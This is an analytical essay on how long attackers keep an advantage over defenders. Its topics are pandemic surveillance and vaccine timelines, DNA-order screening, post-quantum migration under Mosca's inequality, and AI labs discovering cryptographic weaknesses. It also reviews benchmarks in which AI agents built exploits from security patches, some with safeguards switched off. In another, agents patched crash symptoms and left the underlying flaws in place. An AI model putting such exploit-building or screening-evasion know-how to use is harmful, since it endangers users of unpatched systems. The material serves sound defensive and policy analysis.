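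How early such an alarm comes depends on how much of the genetic material in the sewage belongs to the pathogen. Suppose that when 1% of a city's people catch a virus in one week, one in ten million genetic fragments in the sewage comes from it, and that analysts want 100 matching fragments before they raise the alarm. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a week would then raise it when weekly infections reached 1% of the population. If infections double every five days, about 1.6% of the city would have caught the virus by then, or 16,000 people in a city of a million. Reading ten times as many fragments would lower that number to 1,600, but would bring the alarm forward by only 17 days.

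These figures are invented, and real ones vary enormously between viruses. If they are roughly right, sewage monitoring would not have detected COVID-19 in Wuhan any earlier than doctors did, unless the laboratory did a great deal of sequencing. Monitoring would be most useful against an infection that, like HIV, causes no obvious illness for months or years, because doctors could miss it until a large part of the population had it.

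### What a vaccine in 100 days would have saved

In 2021 CEPI proposed cutting the time to develop a vaccine to 100 days, about a third of what the first COVID-19 vaccine took. The G7 and G20 governments backed the idea, now known as the 100 Days Mission, which also covers tests and treatments. Most of the work would happen before an outbreak. Researchers would study each dangerous family of viruses and test a vaccine technology on one member, so that a new relative would need only a small change to the vaccine.

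Shortening the efficacy trial could save the most time. If scientists know which immune response protects people, they can look for it in volunteers' blood within weeks, without waiting for infections. Regulators already accept this for the yearly influenza vaccine. On 30 June 2022, American regulators asked manufacturers to update their COVID-19 boosters against new omicron variants, and they authorised the updated boosters on 31 August. That was an easy case, since hundreds of millions of people had already received the original vaccines.

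Barnsley and colleagues modelled what the mission would have achieved in the COVID-19 pandemic. They fitted a transmission model to estimated excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then moved the start of vaccination 232 days earlier, to 20 April 2020, and kept each country's pace of vaccination unchanged.

| Scenario, to the end of 2021 | Deaths averted, restrictions as they were | Deaths averted, restrictions lifted sooner |
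|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days | 8.33 million | 5.76 million |
| Same, with ample manufacturing and better delivery | 11.01 million | 9.20 million |

The 8.33 million deaths that would have been averted equal 57% of all excess deaths in the period, or about 36,000 for each day gained. They come on top of the nearly 20 million deaths that, by an earlier estimate, the real vaccination campaign prevented in its first year. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the 8.33 million and high-income countries for only 1.33 million, mostly because far more people live in the former. The gap is much smaller per 1,000 people, at 1.44 deaths against 1.10. The remaining difference is consistent with vaccines having reached many poorer countries too late for the delta wave of 2021. In the scenario with restrictions lifted sooner, countries spend an average of 70 fewer days under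 them.

The estimate is probably somewhat high. Vaccination moved as fast as it did from December 2020 partly because companies had spent the preceding months building up production, which they would not have had time to do by April. Barnsley and colleagues point out that earlier vaccination might have changed how the virus evolved, and that people who knew a vaccine was close might have taken more or fewer precautions. CEPI funded the study, but the researchers had full freedom in designing it. Even a result half as large would justify heavy spending on preparation, and the lower row of the table strongly supports putting much of that money into factories and clinics.

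### The mission's first real test

IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) described the 100-day target as "not yet achievable in many areas". The United States, Britain, Germany and France had cut funding for international health and research. American programmes for new COVID-19 vaccines and antiviral drugs had closed, and treatments had been cut the most. The report also noted that hardly anyone had tested the arrangements for starting a response quickly.

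Congo declared its Bundibugyo outbreak four months later, on 15 May, when there was no approved vaccine against the virus. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes the response from inside CEPI. The international emergency declaration came 12 days after the first reports, compared with 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16. CEPI awarded its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of one vaccine for the first trials. Researchers injected the first volunteers 80 days after the first reported case, but there was still no approved vaccine on day 100.

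The efficacy trial in Congo began in October with Ervebo, a vaccine that is licensed against the Zaire virus and may or may not protect against Bundibugyo. A University of Oxford vaccine designed for Bundibugyo joined the trial on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was 199 days after Congo declared the outbreak, the same time Moderna and Pfizer took to get from the COVID-19 genome to their efficacy trials. On this rough comparison, five years of work on the mission had not shortened the time to an efficacy trial.

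The comparison is a little unfair. The figures would shift by days or weeks if measured from the first known patient or the first genome, and IPPS counts from the day the World Health Organization declares an international emergency, which gives 313 days for the COVID-19 vaccine. Trials are also much harder to run in eastern Congo than in the United States. But scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus since 2007 and already had a working vaccine against a close relative, so it should have been one of the easier pathogens to prepare for.

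Manufacturing did not hold the vaccine back, since the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses by the time the efficacy trial began, though a pandemic would require billions. Lurie and Kelland still consider the 100-day goal within reach, and they blame weak surveillance, slow financing and gaps between the steps more than the science. The dates mostly support their explanation of the delays, but don't yet support their view that the goal is within reach. CEPI was asking for another US$128 million at the time, which gave it a reason to present the problem as one that money can solve.

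### Esvelt's case against waiting for a vaccine

Esvelt thinks even a successful 100 Days Mission would be too slow. His main example is the omicron variant of COVID-19, which by his figures had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe 100 days after scientists sequenced it. Growing from a handful of cases to a quarter of the American population in 100 days means doubling about every four days. He expects that a pathogen released deliberately in several places at once would spread even faster, and that a capable attacker could design it to resist known vaccines and drugs.

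He proposes three lines of defence instead. "Delay" means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from people who would misuse them, for instance by not publicly identifying viruses that could cause a pandemic, making research institutions liable for catastrophes, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. "Detect" refers to the sewage network. "Defend" means stopping infections physically, with protective equipment and cleaner air. In the window formula, delay makes the attack date $A$ later, while detection and physical defence make the protection date $P$ earlier.

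Omicron is a weaker precedent than it looks. Most Americans and Europeans had some immunity by then and knew the variant was usually mild for them, so they accepted spread that they would have fought hard to prevent in a deadlier disease. Also, a vaccine that arrives after a quarter of the population has caught the virus can still protect the rest. But Esvelt's point about order holds up well, because if the first months decide how many people die, the defences that matter most are those already in place when the outbreak starts.

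Esvelt's forecast of who might attack is much less certain. He wrote in 2022 that tens of thousands of people could have the means to start a pandemic within a decade if trends continued. This depends on someone first identifying suitable viruses and publishing them, which he said nobody had credibly done. The number of skilled people is also a poor guide to the number of likely attackers, because history suggests that very few people would want to kill indiscriminately.

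### A repair to the screening of DNA orders

Screening is the part of "delay" that works most like computer security. Many companies that make DNA to order check each request against known dangerous sequences. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these checks still worked on dangerous proteins redesigned by AI software. It covered more than 75,000 such variants and four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The systems could not detect the variants reliably, and thousands got through.

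The researchers worked with the screening companies to write and install updates before publishing. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The repair took months, while React's makers fixed their flaw in days. But only a few companies had to install the screening updates, so there was little of the delay that keeps thousands of servers vulnerable after a software fix is ready.

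The 97% detection rate covers only the software-produced variants that the researchers thought most likely to work. All the work was done on computers, and nobody made the proteins to test whether they were still harmful, so some of the variants missed before the repair may have been harmless. Some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders, and the update does nothing about them. Better design software may also require further repairs, so screening is a defence that needs constant upkeep.

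### Masks and lamps that work on any airborne pathogen

Good respirators, ventilation and germicidal light work as well against a new virus as against an old one, so a building that already has them when an outbreak begins has no adaptation lag. The size of the benefit depends on how much transmission they prevent. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections, each infected person infects 2.5 others, and infections double every five days. Preventing 40% of transmission lengthens the doubling time to about 11 days, which results in about 46,000 infections after 100 days instead of 100 million. Preventing 60% stops the growth.

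Esvelt's preferred respirator has a battery-powered fan that pushes filtered air into the mask. He would stockpile enough for the workers who keep food, water, power, policing and health care going, about a tenth of the American population. He estimates that someone who shares a small room with a measles patient could encounter up to 10,000 infectious doses, and that a respirator in perfect condition would reduce that to between one and six. That would be excellent protection against most diseases but might not be enough against measles, and people rarely wear equipment perfectly for weeks. When Esvelt wrote, nobody had developed a version comfortable and foolproof enough for his purpose, though he thought it needed no fundamental advance.

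Germicidal lamps require less effort from people. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres kills viruses and bacteria but doesn't penetrate the outer layer of skin or eyes, so lamps could shine in occupied rooms. At 222 nanometres, a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of the pathogens it reaches. The lamps' usefulness depends on exposure limits, and when Esvelt compared the limits set by two expert bodies, one allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre on the skin per day and the other allowed 23.

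If the dose is spread over an eight-hour day, the higher limit allows a 90% reduction every minute or two. The lower limit allows one every 20 to 40 minutes, which in a well-mixed room is about equivalent to replacing the air three to seven times an hour. Aircraft cabins replace their air more than 20 times an hour. Neither dose would give much protection to two people talking face to face, because the virus travels between them in about a second.

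Laboratory evidence that the light kills germs is strong, but by 2022 nobody had tested how much it reduces infections among people. The lamps then cost US$10,000–20,000 a year for every 100 square metres, and cheaper LED versions needed to become at least 50 times as efficient. A randomised trial of ultraviolet units in the shared areas of South Australian care homes, published in 2025, found a reduction in respiratory infections too small to distinguish from chance. Residents could still infect one another in rooms without a unit, so the trial doesn't rule out a larger effect from putting lamps everywhere.

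These defences can work against an unknown pathogen, but which ones work depends on how it spreads. Lamps and masks would have done nothing against HIV, and in Congo gloves, gowns and safe burials matter far more. For airborne diseases, respirators are the closest to ready, since factories already make good reusable ones for industrial workers. Ventilation also works, but improving it in old buildings is expensive. The new lamps are promising but still experimental. Esvelt's best argument for installing them anyway is that they could pay for themselves by preventing colds and influenza, which would get them into buildings before the next pandemic.

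### What AI has shortened so far

AI has made the most progress on steps done on a computer. IPPS credits AI with improving vaccine design and disease surveillance and finding new uses for existing drugs, and expects it to shorten development considerably. IPPS also warns that similar tools could help people create or modify pathogens. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

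Designing a vaccine like Moderna's takes little time. If AI had eliminated the three days of design and halved the 63 days between design and the first volunteer, the first vaccination would have come on about day 298 instead of day 333. That is only 10% sooner, because the trials would have taken just as long. Still, at the average rate in Barnsley and colleagues' model, vaccinating people 35 days sooner would have saved more than a million lives.

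AI could save far more time where nobody knows what to make, as with an HIV vaccine or a drug that works against a whole family of viruses. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 30* lists an early-stage project from June 2026, during the Congo outbreak, in which the US government's biomedical agency BARDA was looking for AI-assisted ways to discover such a drug for the family that includes Ebola. A drug like this would be most valuable if it had passed its safety trials before an outbreak, so AI's largest contribution may come from work done between outbreaks.

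The later steps have hardly changed. The efficacy trial in Congo enrols the contacts of people with confirmed infections. Health workers have to find and test patients, trace their contacts, persuade those contacts to take part, and then wait to see who falls ill. Lurie and Kelland describe contact tracing in the region as far from adequate. Even paperwork and transport take weeks. Experts convened by the World Health Organization had recommended the Oxford vaccine for the trial by 4 November (WHO, *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances*, 2026), and the first participant received it 26 days later. At the autumn's average rate, Congo confirmed about 1,700 more cases in that time, though a trial's first injections would have prevented few of them.

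## When must defenders start if they can see the attack coming?

Cryptographers have had more than thirty years' notice of one attack on encryption. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles, could quickly solve the problems on which most internet encryption depends. As far as the public knows, no such machine exists yet, so defenders could finish adjusting before the attack works if they start early enough.

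Shor's method threatens public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to. When a browser connects to a bank, for example, each side picks a private number, computes a public number from it and sends the public number to the other. Each side then combines its own private number with the other's public number, which gives both the same key for encrypting the rest of the conversation. An eavesdropper sees the public numbers, but to get the key would have to work out a private number from one of them. By the best published methods, that would take ordinary computers longer than the age of the universe. A large quantum computer running Shor's method might need only hours or days.

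The eavesdropper can also copy the whole conversation today, including the public numbers, and read it once the attack works. Switching to better encryption later does not protect messages already copied. Security officials call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later", a phrase the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) takes from NIST, the American standards agency. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages.

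### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has a simple rule for when to start. Let $x$ be the number of years data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and $z$ the number of years until the attack works. There will be trouble if

$$x + y > z.$$

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, replacement takes 8 years and the attack will work in 12. Records created by year 2 are safe because they stop being sensitive by the time the attack arrives. The six years of records created between then and the end of the replacement in year 8 are exposed. To avoid this, the hospital would have had to start six years ago. This is why Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, urged organisations with long-lived secrets to switch well before large quantum computers exist.

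The last records to use the old encryption lose the most secrecy. Records from year 3 become readable one year too early, and those from year 8 six years too early. If the hospital finished one year sooner, it would expose a sixth less data, but the total loss of secrecy (each record weighted by how many years too early it becomes readable) would fall by 31%.

The example assumes every system switches on the last day. If systems switch at a steady pace over the eight years, only 2.25 years' worth of data is exposed instead of six. The order matters even more. If the hospital spends the first two years moving the systems that hold its ten-year secrets, none of those secrets are exposed. Systems whose data needs only three years of secrecy can safely wait until year 9.

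Public-key cryptography also provides digital signatures, which prove, for instance, that a software update comes from its maker. Signatures are easier to protect in time because a forged update does harm only when a computer accepts it. If every computer stops accepting the old signatures before anyone can forge them, later forgeries fail and no past secrets are exposed. In this simple case defenders need only $y < z$. With the same values of 8 years for $y$ and 12 years for $z$, they could wait four years before starting.

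Some signatures have to last, though. A contract signed in 2020 may have to stand up in court in 2045, when a forger might be able to produce a convincing one with a false date. An independent record that the real contract existed in 2020 would solve this. Many devices are harder to protect because the key for checking updates is built into a chip, so $y$ runs until the owner scraps the device. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA warns that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

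### How long replacement takes

Cryptographers have replaced major standards before, including DES, a cipher for scrambling data, and MD5 and SHA-1, which compute the short file "fingerprints" that digital signatures depend on.

| Old standard | Serious warning | Attack | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Critics called its keys too short in the 1970s | A purpose-built machine found a key in 56 hours in 1998 | NIST began looking for a successor in 1997, published it in 2001 and withdrew DES in 2005 |
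| MD5 | Researchers broke its main guarantee in 2004 | Investigators found spyware with a forged Microsoft signature in 2012 | One Microsoft service was still using MD5 when the forgery was made |
| SHA-1 | Researchers published a theoretical attack in 2005 | Researchers carried one out in February 2017 | The main browsers stopped trusting it in early 2017 |

The browsers stopped trusting SHA-1 within weeks of the first public attack, so $y$ and $z$ were both about 12 years and the defenders finished just in time. With MD5 they were too late, despite having eight years and better alternatives throughout. Old algorithms can also stay in use long after work on replacing them begins. Triple DES, a stopgap that applied the old cipher three times, remained acceptable for American government encryption until the end of 2023, nearly 27 years after the search for a successor began.

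Operators often take weeks or months to install an ordinary software fix, but the fix usually exists soon after someone reports the flaw. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* explains that broken cryptography is worse because a replacement generally takes years to develop, so there is no quick repair unless one is already available. Replacements for the encryption that quantum computers threaten are largely developed. NIST asked for candidates in 2016 and published its first three post-quantum standards, which should resist quantum computers, in August 2024. Defenders must still find and change the old encryption in billions of devices and programs.

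The American government tightened its timetable in 2026. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June executive order, sets dates for the most important civilian systems. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gives the other civilian systems until 2035. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* covers military systems.

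| Systems | Requirement or target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | Use quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google's own systems | Complete the switch | 2029 |
| Priority US civilian systems | New method of agreeing keys | End of 2030 |
| Priority US civilian systems | New signatures | End of 2031 |
| US military systems | Support the new cryptography, then use it | End of 2030, then end of 2031 |
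| Other US civilian systems | Complete the switch | 2035 |

Otto (2026) reports the rule for new purchases and Google's target in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Otto also writes that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but this is true only for priority systems. The deadline for signatures is a year later, which fits the inequality because nobody can harvest signatures for later decryption. The first phase of Vought's plan, in 2026 and 2027, is largely spent finding where agencies use the old encryption.

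Adoption of post-quantum cryptography has been fastest where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that slightly more than half of the traffic from human visitors used post-quantum key agreement. Most of those visitors got it through automatic browser updates. But the figure covers only the link between the browser and Cloudflare, so it is weak evidence about bank mainframes or factory equipment. Adoption of post-quantum signatures was much further behind, and ordinary public websites were not yet using them.

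### How long until the attack works

Nobody knows $z$, the time until a quantum computer can break today's encryption. Vought writes that such a computer may arrive "in the coming decade". Project Eleven, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks on cryptocurrency, thinks it could come by 2030, according to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*. In a 2024 survey of 32 experts for the Global Risk Institute, the average estimated chance of one within ten years was roughly 19 to 34%, depending on how the analysts interpreted the answers. In 2015, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance by 2026 and an even chance by 2031. The first date has nearly passed without a public break, but his odds already made that the likelier outcome, so it is little evidence about the 2031 estimate.

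Better methods can bring forward the date when quantum computers can break today's encryption, even if the machines don't improve. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048, a common form of public-key encryption, would take a machine with 20 million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million in 2025. A government that built such a machine might not announce it, so the University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that the public may not hear of the decisive advances until it is too late.

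These estimates are precise enough to show that the current deadlines leave some data exposed. Priority civilian systems have four years from December 2026 to switch. If the attack first works ten years after that date, data they send just before their deadline will stay secret for six years, and data sent just before a system switches at the end of 2035 will stay secret for one. A priority system's record that must stay secret for ten years is exposed if an agency sends it with the old encryption between now and the end of 2030. If Project Eleven is right about 2030, the attack will arrive at about the same time as the priority deadline, and even short-lived secrets will be at risk.

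### A sudden fall in $z$

Everything so far assumes that defenders can see the attack coming. An attack on public-key encryption could come without warning, because nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't break it. Pimpale (2026) warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI-powered mathematics might produce a way to do so.

Some early signs had appeared by then. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, but none affected a system in use. On 30 November Anthropic published further results on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. According to Otto, the company sees no practical break but has become somewhat less confident in the long-term security of that mathematics.

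Two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch faster, mainly because of unpublished findings. Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography during tests of unreleased models. These weaknesses come from the mathematics on which the cryptography rests, so they are as old as the methods themselves. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

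Outsiders can't check any of this. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code, but confirming a subtler improvement often takes experts a lot of work. Experts don't have the details of these findings, so operators have to rely on the companies and the government. The most persuasive evidence may be that the companies have moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which costs money and would make little sense if they thought the danger was remote.

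To see what such a discovery does to the inequality, take the hospital again, with $x = 10$ and $y = 8$, and suppose it learns today that the attack will work in 4 years instead of 12. The exposed data grows from 6 years' worth to 14:

- 6 years' worth that the hospital has already sent, and that attackers may already have copied
- 4 years' worth that it will send before the attack works
- 4 years' worth that it will send afterwards, which attackers can read at once

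Signatures fail too, because $y$ is now greater than $z$, and for four years attackers could forge updates that the hospital's computers would accept.

If the hospital rushes and finishes in 3 years, it replaces its signatures in time and cuts the exposed data to 9 years' worth. Even an instant replacement would leave 6 years' worth exposed, because nothing it does now protects old recordings. In general, no response can bring the exposure below $x - z$. A hospital that had started 5 years before the news would also have 3 years left, without needing to rush. If there is a 2% chance each year of a sudden break, the chance that it comes before the replacement is finished is about 15% for an 8-year replacement and 8% for a 4-year one.

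Defenders were fortunate that the quantum threat had already made them start. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics from the old ones, so switching to them also protects against the weaknesses that the AI models found. If the models had broken the new standards too, $y$ would have had to include the time to find replacements, which took most of a decade last time.

Two precautions reduce that risk. Vought tells agencies to build systems that let them swap algorithms with little disruption, which would shorten every later $y$. Agencies can also combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both. Vought calls this an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap. It looks more worthwhile now that researchers have found reasons for some doubt about each method, although a quantum computer would still break the old one.

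### Should the laboratories stop looking?

The NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to halt their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). It's unclear how far they complied. Reuters' sources, as retold in Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google had nearly stopped such work in November. OpenAI had reportedly paused too. VandeHei was not sure that all the companies had paused, and their joint statement did not announce a pause.

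Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) also reports that the agency is now considering lasting restrictions. These could include security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking research, limits on what customers can do with commercial models, and a requirement that the NSA see significant findings first. The agency has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that endangers American systems could also help it read foreign messages.

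Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure that gives defenders time to respond, but argues against slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived years of determined attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though tighter rules on research would not obviously hurt or help it.

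In Mosca's inequality, delaying the attack by a year has the same effect as finishing the replacement a year sooner. But a pause in the laboratories' work delays the attack only if that work would have brought it closer, through theft or publication. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear theft by China. If a hostile state would have found the weakness by itself at the same time, the pause doesn't change $z$, the time until the attack, and deprives defenders of their warning. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which makes independent discovery look likely, although they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

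Goldwasser's argument is strongest for tests of the new standards, because a flaw is much easier to fix if it is found before everyone has adopted them. Green made a similar point in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), saying that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at attacking cryptography than while the world is changing it. The argument is weaker for turning known weaknesses in the old encryption into complete attacks. Defenders already know they have to replace it, so a finished attack would add little to the warning but would let a thief steal much more.

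### Early windows outside cryptography

A window can open before the attack exists if attackers can collect something now that becomes dangerous later, as they do in harvesting. If a scientist publishes the genome of a virus that could cause a pandemic, very few people may be able to make the virus that year. More people will be able to make it as the equipment gets cheaper and easier to use, and by then nobody can withdraw the genome. The last chance to prevent the harm is before publication, possibly decades before an attack. Esvelt's proposal to keep such information from spreading depends on this reasoning.

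A long warning is also useless until someone acts on it, as the lack of a Bundibugyo vaccine showed. In cryptography, 22 years passed between Shor's discovery and NIST's call for replacements. That delay was defensible while quantum computers were tiny laboratory devices, but an organisation that still hasn't listed where it uses the old encryption has less excuse. It can make the list without knowing $z$, and it can only guess at $y$ until the list exists.

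## Does AI speed up attackers more than defenders?

AI lengthens a window of advantage whenever it saves attackers more days than it saves defenders. Researchers have measured in some detail how much time AI saves attackers, but they know much less about how much it saves defenders. In *SoK*, a review from the American standards agency NIST and two universities, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found that repair is the least measured part of AI's work on software flaws.

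### How quickly AI turns a fix into an attack

Working out what an update fixed is hardest when the maker releases only compiled programs, which lack the names and comments found in source code. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this for 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects. The agents received each program compiled with and without the fix, but no source code or description of the flaw. To show it had found the flaw, an agent had to produce an input that crashed only the unfixed version. To show it could exploit the flaw, it had to break into a server running that version and read a secret file.

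The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6, found the flaw in 88 tasks and broke in on 20. Attempts cost $28 on average, or about $140 per successful break-in, including failed attempts. Much of the ability came from letting the model reason for longer. On a set of 20 tasks, Codex broke in five times at its maximum reasoning setting, at $31 an attempt, and never with reasoning switched off, at about $2 an attempt.

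When Wijayadi and colleagues ran those 20 tasks without giving Codex the fixed version, it found 11 flaws instead of 18 and broke in twice instead of five times. The difference of three break-ins could be luck, but the difference in flaws found is harder to attribute to luck. A review of all 26 break-ins by the three agents tested found that the fix had pointed directly to the exploited flaw in 17 of them. In four others, Codex judged the repaired flaw too weak to use and looked for a better one in the same old version of the program.

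These were old flaws on test servers, and the companies had switched off their models' safeguards. The programs also lacked some standard protections. Codex had broken into 20 of them. When the researchers rebuilt those 20 with the protections on, it broke into only two, though some of the drop may be chance. Much current software has such protections, so the 20% figure is probably too high for that software.

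Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, used more recent fixes. They work at Anthropic and tested its model Mythos Preview on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview had its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight after about 12 hours. The fixes had been visible in Firefox's public code for a median of 19 days before users received them, so an attacker with this model could have been ready more than two weeks before most users had any way to protect themselves. (The test left out the rest of the browser, which has further defences.)

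They then gave Mythos Preview 21 flaws in the core of Windows, but no source code. It built eight exploits that turned an ordinary user account into full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Microsoft's update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model triggered 13 of those 14. Operators who use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may therefore be relying on a judgement about human attackers.

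Few people had access to Mythos Preview at the time. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a similar experiment with GLM 5.3. The Chinese company Z.ai released this open-weight model in August. Using only information that was public when each version came out, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let a web page read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

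Once the experiment was set up, each attack on Firefox using GLM 5.3 cost about $1,000 and took between 12 and 48 hours. The set-up and early trials brought the total to more than $100,000, although a real attacker might not need all of them. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about the same spending. But the maker of GLM 5.3 can't withdraw the model, and none of the companies that hosted it for the experiment blocked the work.

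| Test | Model | Working exploits | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs (Wijayadi and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 | 20 of 100 tasks | $28 per attempt | 2.1 hours per attempt |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 6 of 100 | $15 per attempt | 1.3 hours per attempt |
| | Kimi K3 | 0 of 100 | $38 per attempt | 5.8 hours per attempt |
| Part of Firefox (Xiao and colleagues) | Mythos Preview | 8 of 18 fixes | not given | about 12 hours for all eight |
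| Windows core (same) | Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 fixes | about $2,000 per exploit | up to 5.7 hours |
| Whole Firefox browser (Ament and colleagues) | GLM 5.3 | 6 of 6 releases | about $1,000 per release | 12 to 48 hours |

AI's ability to build exploits improved abruptly in 2026. In the Firefox test by Carlini and colleagues described earlier, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit 2 times and Mythos Preview 181 times, though many of these successes were on the same flaws. Xiao and colleagues counted distinct exploits on their own set of Firefox flaws and found one for Opus 4.6 and eight for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown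 Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had built working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux flaws it had reproduced.

Besides building an exploit, attackers have to find vulnerable targets, reach them and avoid detection, and none of these experiments timed that work. In Mandiant's 2020 analysis, which Xiao and colleagues cite, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws. Still, exploit building was the step that most needed scarce experts, so it is reasonable to expect much of that month to disappear.

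### How well AI repairs flaws

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the largest public test of automatic repair, the AI Cyber Challenge. Its organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs, and competing teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems together found 54 and repaired 43, and DARPA put the average time at 45 minutes. By comparison, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported in 2021.

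A repair can pass the usual tests and still be wrong. Many evaluations give an AI agent an input that crashes the program and count the repair as good if the crash stops. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one part of a program packed its data wrongly and another part crashed when it read the result. An agent added a check where the program crashed. That stopped the reported crash, but the program still packed the data wrongly, so other parts that read it could still fail.

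Shen and colleagues applied a stricter test to 11 agents on 213 flaws. A repair had to stop the original crash, withstand other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and keep the program working correctly on ordinary input. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of cases, but the best of them, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved only 59.2%. The top three systems from DARPA's contest solved between 30% and 48%. Sixty-seven flaws remained unsolved by any agent, and raising the spending limit as much as fivefold made little difference.

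Shen and colleagues made the test hard by keeping only flaws whose cause lies away from the point of the crash. They also moved the flaws into newer code so that agents couldn't repeat fixes from their training data. On an easier, older test, about a quarter of the agents' repairs closely resembled the ones human developers had published. So 59% is probably too low for a typical flaw, and 97% is much too high.

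People also make bad repairs. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. The corresponding figure for the best agent in Shen and colleagues' test is 18%, on harder flaws. A wrong repair that nobody notices is worse than a slow one, because the operator believes the machine is safe and stops looking, so the protection date $P$ defined earlier never arrives.

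Results are better when the software maker's own engineers review the AI's output. After getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes 271 of the flaws to a single pass of the model over the code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and better ways of steering them and filtering their reports.

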